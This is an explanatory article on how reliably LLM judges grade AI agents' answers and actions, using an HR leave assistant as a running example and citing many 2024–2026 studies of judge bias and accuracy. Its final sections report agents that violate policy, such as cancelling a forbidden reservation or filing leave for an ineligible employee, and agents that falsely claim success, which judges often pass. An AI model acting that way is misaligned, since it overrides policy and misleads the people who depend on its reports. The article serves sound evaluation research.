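Rewriting vague criteria may not bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a rubric without using human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people. The judges had presumably settled on one reading of the criteria, which was not always the human one. A team therefore can't validate a rubric by checking that two models agree.

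Judge models also seem to disagree more often on optional criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judge models gave the same verdict 74% of the time on "nice-to-have" criteria and about 81% of the time on more important ones. This is another reason to keep optional facts out of a pass/fail rule.

Copilot Studio's custom graders work in a similar way, with the team's own instructions and pass/fail labels. Microsoft's *Custom graders in Copilot Studio* reports that ten graders were over 98% accurate on 540 conversations when the instructions and labels were "clear, scoped, and mutually exclusive". This is higher than in any of the studies above, but the post doesn't give the share of conversations that deserved to fail, so the figure is hard to interpret.

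### Information the agent never retrieved

Many products judge completeness without a list, because nobody has written one for the questions that employees ask. The judge then has to work out what a complete answer would contain, and the obvious source is the documents that the agent retrieved.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio's analytics for live answers measure completeness by how fully the response covers the content of the retrieved document. So if the agent fails to retrieve another document with more information on the question, the analytics don't count that information as missing.

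Suppose the company keeps its leave policy in two files, one on how much leave employees get and one on how to apply. An agent that retrieves only the first file gives answer B. B addresses the question, the file supports it, and it includes everything relevant in the file. The analytics could rate B as good, although the employee still doesn't know how to apply.

The general-quality grader used before release may have the same limitation. Its documentation defines completeness more broadly, as providing "all necessary information", but also says that the grader works from the retrieved documents and the conversation. It needs no expected answer, so it seems to have no information about the second file.

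TREC avoids this problem because its fact lists come from relevant documents found by many systems, so a system loses credit for facts in documents it failed to find. A company can get the same protection for its important questions by writing expected answers. Microsoft lets teams run the "compare meaning" grader alongside the general-quality one. If an answer passes general quality but fails against the expected answer, the agent may have a search problem, which changing its writing instructions would not fix.

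### Requiring every criterion

The general-quality grader's four criteria are relevance, groundedness, completeness and "abstention", which is whether the agent attempted to answer. If a response misses any of them, the grader flags it for improvement.

This rule has an obvious appeal, since each of the four bad leave answers fails at least one criterion and no amount of relevance makes up for an invented requirement. But every added criterion is another chance to fail a good answer. Suppose the relevance, groundedness and completeness judges each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their errors are independent. The share of good answers that pass all three is

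0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

so about 14% of good answers fail. If the three judges always made their mistakes on the same answers, only 5% would fail. If they never did, 15% would. For an agent that gives 80 good answers in 100, that means between 4 and 12 false fails.

Combining the judges helps more with bad answers that fail several criteria. Suppose each judge misses 30% of the answers that should fail its criterion, again independently. E fails all three criteria, so an answer like it would pass only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). D's only fault is its invented sentence, so an answer like it would pass about 27% of the time. That is slightly less than the 30% with the groundedness judge alone, because the other two judges sometimes fail it by mistake. Most of the remaining false passes will therefore be answers with a single fault, which people may also find hard to notice.

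The errors are probably not independent, especially if one prompt asks for all the verdicts. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade student essays and found a halo effect, in which the sub-scores a judge gives in one reply all reflect the same impression of the essay. Grading each quality in a separate call halved the effect. Microsoft doesn't say whether its grader uses one call or several.

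A halo effect would bring the share of good answers that fail closer to 5%, but it would also make the criteria less useful. A fluent style may lead the judge to pass an answer on all three, and an unsupported claim may lower the answer's relevance grade as well. Judging each criterion in a separate call costs more and may fail more good answers, but it gives the team a better idea of what to fix.

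Some evaluations balance the criteria in a single score instead of requiring an answer to meet all of them. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports an F1 score that combines the share of sentences that the sources support with the share of required facts that the text covers. On the leave question, the sources support every sentence in B, but B covers only half the required facts, so its F1 is 0.67. D covers all the facts, and the sources support two of its three sentences, so its F1 is 0.80. This kind of score is useful for comparing systems that write long reports, where some omissions and errors are inevitable. It is less suitable for approving an HR answer, because D would pass a threshold of 0.75 despite containing an invented requirement.

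### When the agent is right to decline

Suppose an employee asks, "Can I split my parental leave into two periods?" The HR document doesn't mention this, so the best reply is probably "The policy doesn't say. Please ask HR." Read literally, the general-quality rule fails this reply because the agent didn't attempt an answer. Microsoft's description of the grader doesn't explain how it scores a correct refusal, and the later post on custom graders lists only the other three criteria. If the grader fails correct refusals, an agent that correctly declines will score no better than one that invents a rule, so a team whose agent should sometimes decline needs to test this before relying on the pass rate.

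The judge can't tell whether declining was right from the reply alone. *AbstentionBench* (2025) solves this by labelling every question in advance according to whether the agent should decline. The judge decides only whether the reply declines, and a program compares that with the label. This is a fairly easy task for a judge. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), a judge's verdicts on whether a response declined matched human labels 96% of the time. The complete rule for the HR assistant could be:

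| | The agent answers | The agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the answer | Grade it on the three criteria | Fail |
| The documents do not contain the answer | Fail | Pass |

It helps to report the two kinds of refusal separately, because an agent that always declines would pass every question in the bottom row. *Abstain-R1* (2026) measures how often a model declines questions it could have answered and how often it declines questions that have no answer. It also checks whether the model gives the right reason for declining. For an HR assistant, a useful refusal would explain what the policy doesn't cover and whom to ask.

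Labels for whether the agent should answer or decline depend on which documents are considered. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025), an answer is correct only if the passages given to the model include a relevant one, and otherwise the model should decline. That is a fair test of the model that writes the answer, but it also counts declining as correct when the agent's search missed a file containing the answer the employee needed. To test the whole agent, the team should base its labels on all the company's documents.

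### Completeness against groundedness

Many questions fall between these cases because the documents answer only part of them. If the company had never written down how to apply for leave, an agent could invent a procedure, and its answer would look complete but be ungrounded. It could also say, "You get 16 weeks after one year of service. The policy doesn't explain how to apply, so please ask HR." A careful person would accept the second answer. A judge whose fact list includes the application procedure would fail it, but a judge using the narrower definition, which measures completeness against the retrieved document, would pass it. A team that uses a fact list can get the same result by telling the judge to also pass an answer that correctly states which information the documents lack.

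Completeness and groundedness also conflict when the documents contain all the required facts. A longer answer is more likely to include them all, but with each extra claim the agent may add something unsupported or the judge may reject something true. A team that rewrites its agent's instructions to fix incomplete answers should also watch the groundedness results, because a combined pass rate could stay the same while ungrounded answers replace incomplete ones.

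The table below shows the verdicts that error-free judges would give the five leave answers. To pass, an answer must have no unsupported claims and must contain all four required facts. None of the answers declines, so the attempt criterion makes no difference. C fails on completeness because one of the required facts is 16 weeks and C gives a different number. A judge that checked only whether the answer covers both parts of the question would pass C on completeness, so the wrong number could be caught only under groundedness.

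| | Relevance | Groundedness | Completeness | All criteria required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (paraphrase) | Pass | Pass (4 of 4 claims) | Pass (4 of 4 facts) | Pass |
| B (half the answer) | Pass | Pass (2 of 2 claims) | Fail (2 of 4 facts) | Fail |
| C (wrong number) | Pass | Fail (3 of 4 claims) | Fail (3 of 4 facts) | Fail |
| D (invented approval) | Pass | Fail (4 of 5 claims) | Pass (4 of 4 facts) | Fail |
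| E (off the subject) | Fail | Fail (0 of 2 claims) | Fail (0 of 4 facts) | Fail |

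## 2024 onwards: tests of the judges show where they err

The last table shows the verdicts that judges would give if they made no mistakes. Since 2024, researchers have tested real judges in two main ways. In one, they change something that should make no difference, such as the order of two answers, and count how often the verdict changes. In the other, they give the judge answers whose correct verdict they already know. Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows how often it errs, and these tests help explain why.

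### Damaging good answers

Human labels are expensive, so *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges without them. A program takes a good answer and damages a copy of it by cutting off the last sentences, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, deleting names or repeating sentences. A judge that compares the two versions should prefer the original. For example, changing 16 to 26 in the expected answer about parental leave gives answer C, and cutting the second sentence gives answer B.

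KC took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged each one in five ways, at two levels of severity. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model small enough for a laptop, then compared each damaged answer with its original in both orders, which made 200 judgements per language. When the judge picked a winner in English, it chose the original 81.5% of the time. KC acknowledges that ten answers per language are too few for precise figures.

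The method works only if the damage makes the answer worse. Swapping the two sentences of the leave answer hardly harms it, so a judge that preferred the swapped version would not be clearly wrong. Mechanical damage may also be easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes. KC's list includes nothing like answer D, in which a fluent, plausible sentence is false. The list also covers records of agents' tool calls, which raise separate problems.

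### The order of the answers

In a pairwise comparison, the model's verdict depends on the whole prompt, including the order of the answers, and nothing in the procedure prevents that order from affecting the result. The order should rarely matter if one answer is clearly better, but if the model can't distinguish their quality, a slight bias towards one position can decide the verdict.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest test of this effect. The test ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and produced about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench records which answers people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers, including answers to mathematics and coding problems, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer originally always came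 first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would have scored 100%. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions.

One measure of position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the answer shown first, when every pair is shown in both orders. On MT-Bench, this bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Newer and larger models were mostly less biased, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still had a bias of 8.3 points.

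A judge that favours neither position overall can still change its verdict on many pairs when the answers are swapped, if some changes favour the first answer and others the second. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted these changes. The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, while GPT-4o-mini did so on 13% and 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed their verdicts less often there than on MT-Bench. This pattern fits the idea that order matters most when the judge is unsure.

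Some of these changes would happen without any swap, because a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured the two effects separately. They asked 19 models for the probability that experienced researchers would prefer one of two AI safety research proposals. Swapping the proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's probability by an average of 25 points, and repeating the question in the same order changed it by 16. For Claude Fable 5, both figures were 4 points, so the order had no visible effect beyond the variation between repeated answers.

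The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results, or to call the pair a tie when the verdicts differ, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2023. This cancels a constant leaning towards one position but requires twice as many judgements. It can't correct errors caused by the judge's lack of knowledge. In TASTE, models whose probabilities moved more after a swap tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.46), even though Baig and colleagues had averaged the two orders. A pair whose verdict depends on the order is a good candidate for a person to check.

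Grading one answer at a time, as most product graders do, avoids the problem and may reduce accuracy only slightly. Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time when it compared proposals and 58% when it scored each one separately.

### Length

Longer answers often contain more of what the reader needs, so a judge can do fairly well by treating length as a sign of quality, but it then overrates needlessly long answers. To isolate this effect, a tester has to add length without adding information, which KC did by repeating sentences. The small Qwen judge preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 English judgements (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%).

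Norman and colleagues looked for the same bias by calculating the correlation between the answers' difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench. It was practically zero, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length matters much less than it did in tests of 2023 models. That seems likely for ordinary comparisons, but their measure is less direct than padding answers because the longer and shorter answers also differed in content. They also used only one set of instructions and warn that the bias may remain under others.

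When a judge grades an HR assistant's answers, giving it a list of required facts is a better safeguard than telling it to ignore length, because an answer that repeats "16 weeks" still earns no credit for the deadline it omits. If the company wants brief answers, brevity needs its own criterion.

### Preference for the judge's own or familiar text

Using the same model as agent and judge is convenient, but the judge may then favour its own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on this problem. Judges can recognise text they wrote and tend to favour it, and later work linked this preference to familiarity, meaning how close the text is to what the judge might have written. If that explanation is right, a judge could also favour another company's model that writes similarly.

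A judge may give its own model a high score out of favouritism or because that model's answer really is better. To help tell these apart, DeShong and colleagues compared each judge with a control judge. They had trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, one from the Qwen family and one from IBM's Granite family. A Qwen judge might, for example, score the Qwen coach half a point above the Granite coach. If an unrelated judge finds the same gap, it probably reflects quality, but if the unrelated judge finds no gap, the Qwen judge may be favouring the model from its own family.

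They also checked whether the judges favoured the source of the training data. Claude had written all the training examples, so coaches trained on more of them might write more like Claude and get higher scores from a judge biased towards such text. None of the five judges met the criterion for either kind of favouritism. The test used 200 scenarios and required a clear statistical difference, so it could have missed a small preference. No dental expert had graded the answers.

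This result comes from one specialised task and doesn't overturn the earlier findings. Using a judge from another model family is still a sensible precaution, though it may not be a complete one because that judge may still favour text that is familiar to it. The team can test for the problem by having two judges from different families grade the same answers from two different agents. People can also write answers to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so a team should be more careful with scores that someone has a reason to inflate.

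### The wording of the instructions

Words such as "sound" or "acceptable" leave the judge to decide how much evidence a pass requires, and a small change of wording can change its standard. Testers measure this effect by changing only the instructions and keeping the model, the answers and the human labels the same.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tested judges on research proposals. Its original labels of sound and unsound came from reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference, but those reviewers had seen the results as well as the plan, so experts relabelled 327 proposals from the plan alone. With standard instructions, the judges passed on average 91% of the sound proposals and 65% of the unsound ones. With harsher instructions, they passed 15% of the unsound ones.

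The overall improvement was smaller, because the harsher judges also rejected many more sound proposals. A combined score that weights performance on sound and unsound proposals equally rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%. Like the stricter groundedness prompts for GPT-5, the new wording mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. A team that edits its judge's prompt between two versions of its agent can't tell how much of the change in the pass rate came from the agent.

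Telling a judge to ignore something may not work either. In TASTE, some pairs of proposals answered the same research question, and the prompt included that question but told the judge not to focus on how well each proposal answered it. An analysis of the judges' written explanations found that 42% of verdicts on these pairs still rested mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points for five of the leading models, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 18 such pairs.

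Leaving out material the judge doesn't need is a better protection than telling the judge to disregard it. For example, a judge that should grade an answer's relevance and ignore whether it is true can work without the HR document.

### Less-resourced languages

Models learn from much more text in some languages than in others, and a judge that understands a language poorly will miss errors in it. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges on the correct answers from datasets that contain the same items in every language. Only the language varied, so differences in a judge's scores couldn't come from differences in the quality of the questions or answers. Because every answer was correct, the test could reveal false fails but not false passes.

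KC tests whether the judge can tell an original answer from a damaged version. The small Qwen judge preferred the original in 83.5% of its decisions in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. When the order of the answers was reversed, it kept the same verdict on only 48% of the Swahili pairs and 63% of the English ones. With so few source answers, the difference between Hindi and English means little, but the drop for Swahili is large enough to take seriously for this judge.

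*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found almost no difference between languages in an easier task. Two mid-sized judges, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen-3 14B, compared answers to multiple-choice questions with a reference answer. Their accuracy was about 97% in Arabic, German, English, Spanish and French, while pattern matching reached 88% to 90%. All five languages have plenty of written text, and the judge only had to recognise which option the answer gave. The result supports giving the judge a reference in the user's language, but doesn't show that the same judge could grade a free-form answer in Swahili. A company with staff in several countries needs labelled answers in each language, and may have to use a stronger judge or human graders for some languages.

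### Tasks the judge cannot do itself

A judge may interpret an answer correctly and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Without a reference answer, it may have to do a difficult calculation itself to check the result. If it can't, it can assess only the answer's style and apparent logic, and a wrong answer can be good on both. GPT-4's earlier mistake over the price of three books was a mild case, because it could do the sum when it hadn't seen the wrong total.

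JudgeBench, from 2024, was designed to expose this weakness by using labels for correctness instead of preference. The table compares six of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested on JudgeBench in 2026. Agreement is the share of verdicts that matched the labels, and position bias is how far the verdicts on MT-Bench were from an even split.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | Position bias (points) |
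|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0.45 | 67% | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 65% | 0.29 | 19.2 |

On MT-Bench, the six judges scored almost equally well. On JudgeBench, Opus 4.6 was wrong on about one pair in 23 and GPT-4o on one in three. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of all 21 judges on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so a team that chose it for its agreement with human preferences would have had a poor judge of correctness.

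This benchmark is therefore no longer very difficult for the best judges, even without extended reasoning, which Norman and colleagues switched off in models that had it. Judges now reach their limit on harder tasks. Agents are also improving, so a team that upgrades its agent but keeps an old judge may find that the judge can no longer check the agent's work.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict helps if it can solve the problem itself. Giving it a reference answer helps even if it can't, because it then only has to compare the agent's answer with the reference. Both methods reduced GPT-4's mistakes in the 2023 mathematics test, the reference answer more than the reasoning. But many tasks have no reference answer, and for some of them nobody can quickly establish the right answer.

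### Work that is hard to check

Nobody knows in advance whether a research project will succeed, so TASTE uses researchers' opinions as its standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. At first the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs of proposals, hardly more than chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

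The best model, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others ranged from 41% to 59%. With 92 pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points, so only Fable 5 could be distinguished from chance, and only barely. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

With more reasoning, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. It was the only one of the five models tested at different effort settings that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Reasoning first therefore improves accuracy much less reliably on questions of this kind than on arithmetic.

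Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that both the researchers and the models might do better with more time and better tools. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. The labels also record the researchers' preferences, which may not match what would turn out to be most useful. *TASTE* therefore shows that models are poor at predicting this group's opinions, which doesn't establish that they are poor judges of research.

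*rTaste* (2026) tested how well agents judge their own proposals. The agents read a recent paper, proposed five inexpensive experiments and judged which was best. The study found no evidence that their choice was better than the experiment they had written first. Three language models audited the results, so the standard is imperfect here too. Still, a model that can produce a good proposal may not be able to pick it out from its others.

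Most questions to an HR assistant are far easier to check than a research plan. But some agents write strategies, give career advice or draft performance reviews. A judge's overall score for such work deserves little trust unless its scores on similar examples have matched the opinions of several qualified people.

### High agreement and steady verdicts can mislead

Norman and colleagues argue that researchers rely too heavily on raw agreement. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B matched 66% of the labels, but its kappa was only 0.28 because guessing would have matched about half of them.

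On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. Even if chance agreement were 50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, but the published kappa is 0.51. The rest of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa includes them. If chance agreement is one third, as the paper assumes for three possible verdicts, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to agreement of about 67%. That is close to GPT-4's 66% agreement with people in 2023 when ties were counted. Raw agreement therefore overstates a judge's skill because it includes chance agreement and, probably, because it leaves out ties.

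A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always chooses the first answer, for example, would give the same verdict every time. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024) found that judges gave very similar results when an evaluation was repeated, and presented this as evidence that they were trustworthy. The similar results show that the verdicts were not a matter of luck, but they don't rule out a consistent bias.

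Norman and colleagues found two judges that were consistent but biased. Over repeated runs at temperature zero, Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988. These two also had the largest position biases of the 21 judges, at 19.2 and 12.5 points. Running either judge again would have reproduced its bias. The researchers recommend checking reliability and position bias together, on at least two benchmarks, one of preferences and one of correctness.

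### Too lenient or too strict

Judges don't always err in the same direction, so a team can't simply assume that their scores are too high or too low. The judges in *SoundnessBench* passed most of the unsound proposals, but a judge in a test on fire-safety law made nearly all its mistakes by failing good answers.

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collected 876 questions that people had asked South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the officials' answers. One person asked whether an open corridor counts towards a building's floor area, which can affect what fire equipment the building must have. GPT-4o graded answers to such questions against the official ones, giving each a 1 or 0 with no explanation. To check its grading, two of the researchers used the official answers and the relevant laws to label answers that GPT-4o had itself written. They agreed closely with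 each other (kappa 0.88). The figures are percentages of all the answers they checked.

| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 61.2 | 0.9 (false passes) | 62.1 |
| Judge fails | 10.8 (false fails) | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of the answers, and kappa works out at 0.74. It failed 97% of the incorrect answers (specificity) but passed only 85% of the correct ones (sensitivity), so the pass rate was 62% when 72% of the answers were correct. GPT-4o was grading its own writing, but it wrongly failed twelve answers for every one it wrongly passed, so any preference for its own text was too weak to make it lenient here.

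Chae and colleagues trace most of the false fails to short official answers. With an official answer to compare against, GPT-4o didn't need to know fire-safety law, but it treated that answer as the complete standard and rejected more specific answers whose extra details were correct. The rare false passes included general answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

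The same could happen with the HR assistant. If the expected answer were only "16 weeks", a judge might fail answer A for adding the one-year condition. The team could write fuller expected answers, or give the judge the HR document and tell it to accept extra details that the document supports. The team would then have to check that the judge still failed answer D for its invented approval.

Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient depends on the combination of model, instructions and material. Having a reference or a list does not always make a judge too strict. The SLR-Eval panel had explicit criteria and denied credit too often, but GPT-4.1 had a list of facts in the 2025 TREC evaluation and was more generous than people. A team can find the direction of its judge's errors only by labelling some of its own agent's answers. With enough labelled answers, it can also correct the pass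 rate statistically.

### Panels of judges

A panel can reduce errors that its members make separately. The earlier figure of 2.8% for a majority of three judges, each wrong 10% of the time, assumed that their errors were independent. If instead all three judges misgrade the same 8 in every 100 answers and make their remaining mistakes independently, each is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong about 8.1% of the time. Using three judges instead of one then removes less than a fifth of the errors.

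Judges that share a weakness are likely to make the same mistakes. Three models that know little Swahili will often miss the same error, and three models with the same short reference answer may all reject the same correct detail. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore sets out to measure how independent judges' errors are, as well as how accurate the judges are. Its plan includes calculating the gain from combining the judges' verdicts and the correlation between their errors. A team with human labels can more simply count the answers that every judge got wrong.

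Panels can still help. DeShong and colleagues cite a study in which several small judges from different families followed human ratings more closely than one large judge did. However, SLR-Eval's panel of judges from three companies gained only about one percentage point over a single verdict. The differences between judges on JudgeBench suggest that replacing a weak judge with a stronger one may help more than adding two weak ones.

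Disagreement within a panel also shows which answers a person should read first. In the dental hygiene study, one judge reported invented statements that none of the other four reported. A majority vote would have discarded its reports. They may well have been false alarms, but four judges can also miss the same mistake. No expert had graded the answers, so the study couldn't show whether the reports were correct.

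## Grading agents that take actions

The judges described so far grade what an agent writes. Many agents also cancel bookings, issue refunds or file forms, then write a message about what they did. The message can be relevant, complete and polite even if the action failed or should never have happened. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the data when the task ends. A transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

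Suppose the HR assistant can now file leave requests, and an employee writes, "Please file my parental leave from 1 March." In each of the four runs below, the agent ends with the same message, "Done. Your parental leave request is filed and starts on 1 March." The last three columns show verdicts on each run. The first is from a judge that reads only this message, the second from a program that checks whether the agent called the two required tools (start-date lookup and filing), and the third from a program that compares the HR portal's records with the correct result.

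| What the agent did | Final message | Required tools | Resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed a year of service and filed the request | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Did the same, but the portal returned an error and saved nothing | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Found only eight months of service and filed the request anyway | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Filed for an eligible employee without looking up the start date | Pass | Fail | Pass |

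In the last run, the agent was lucky that the employee was eligible, and the next employee may not be. A grader that knows the policy and reads every tool result in the full transcript has enough information to catch all three bad runs.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio has a built-in test method called "capability usage". A Microsoft notice republished by itelio describes a grader, due for general release on 31 March 2026, that checks whether the agent invoked every tool and topic on the team's list. This check would catch the fourth run but not the second or third, because a call that fails or breaks a rule can still count as a call.

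### Faults that the reply does not show

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much a judge can learn from the final reply. At a simulated support desk, a script that always followed the written refund procedure produced 100 clean runs. A program then changed one step in copies of those runs, such as skipping the eligibility check, to make 300 faulty ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply to the customer stayed the same.

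Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, judged the runs from only the customer's request and the reply. When a planted fault left the reply unchanged, the judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean original, so it couldn't tell them apart. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Testing only the faulty runs would have made the judge seem able to detect these faults, so a team that plants faults to test its judge should also have it grade the clean originals.

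When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it missed most of the false statements in replies. In another 50 runs, the program had added one of four invented promises to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The judge caught one of the four all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. These are the same kind of fault as the invented approval in answer D. The final message therefore still needs a groundedness check against the tool results, even when a judge checks the agent's steps.

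An agent's own mistakes may also be harder to catch than planted ones. When Qwen ran the support desk, a rule-based program found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and the step-by-step judge flagged only 6 of those 13.

Even with the transcript, a judge can give too much weight to the agent's own account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how well judges separate real successes from runs where the agent wrongly claimed success. The runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and other businesses under written policies. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a judge rates a random failure as more likely to have failed than a random success, so 0.5 is guessing. No combination of the five judge models and five kinds of prompt exceeded 0.65. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification did not help (0.632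 with it, 0.640 without).

The judges rated failure as more likely when the agent admitted it than when the agent falsely claimed success. They seem to have responded to the agent's wording. A detector trained for this task scored 0.953 on the same data, so the runs contained usable evidence.

Other judges are too strict. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a Mistral model flagged 97% of customer-service runs as failures, including all 64 successes. The paper points out that a correct run and one where the agent omitted a necessary change can both end with a polite hand-off, so the transcript alone may not show whether the run succeeded.

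One precaution is to tell the judge which parts of the record to trust. The judge's prompt in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) lists tool results and database changes as trusted evidence and the agent's claims, such as "Done!", as untrusted. It also requires the judge to verify exact recipients, phone numbers and dates, and to check for unnecessary actions.

### Four graders on the same 2,160 episodes

Companies often use a judge on live conversations because they have no record of the correct final data. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested whether a judge is a fair substitute for a check of the data. Two agent models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from tau2-bench, for a total of 2,160 episodes. An episode is one complete conversation about a customer's request. Four graders scored every episode:

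- The benchmark's own database check compares the final data and the required actions with a prepared answer.
- A judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls.
- The same judge also gets the company's policy document.
- A simple rule compares whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one.

In one episode, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The database check and the rule fail the episode, but the judge passes it.

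In one comparison, a language-model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded an episode twice, but it agreed with a database check on only 56.2% of episodes. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the database check failed, and failed just 17 that the check passed. These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all episodes, while the database check passed about 53%.

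To find out which grader was right, two people independently labelled 120 episodes. They decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy and whether its decision to change the data or leave it unchanged was right. They didn't see any grader's verdict or the benchmark's answers. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. The table's agreement and error figures cover only whether the agent handled the task correctly, and the errors are percentages of all episodes.

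| Grader | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails | Forbidden changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 of 11 |
| Rule (change expected or not) | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 of 11 |
| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 of 11 |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 11 of 11 |

A grader that passed every episode would have agreed with people 56.8% of the time, and the judge did hardly better. Shortening the judge's input could have hidden evidence, but with complete transcripts the judge still passed 10 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and all 11 with it.

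The rule's perfect result on forbidden changes is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the definition of a forbidden change includes the rule's own test. Im counted a change as forbidden if people judged the decision wrong and the benchmark expected no change, and the rule also checks whether the benchmark expected no change. A fairer comparison uses all 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision about changing data to be wrong. The database check caught 40 of these and the rule caught 24, while the two versions of the judge caught 8 and 9. In most of the episodes the rule missed, the agent was right to change something but made the wrong change or made it at the wrong time.

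Im then tested stronger judges on complete transcripts of the 120 labelled episodes. The last column covers the 55 episodes that people considered correct in all three respects.

| Judge | Agreement on the task | Forbidden changes passed | Correct episodes failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 of 11 | 1 of 55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 61.5% | 11 of 11 | 0 of 55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 of 11 | 4 of 55 |
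| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 61.5% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 of 11 | 11 of 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 58.0% | 0 of 11 | 40 of 55 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the older models, and without the policy document it made about as many false passes as false fails. Adding the document made almost no difference to the weaker judges, but GPT-5.6 Sol then caught every forbidden change and failed most of the correct episodes. A team that adds its policy to a judge's prompt should therefore retest the judge on episodes that people have found correct, as well as on violations.

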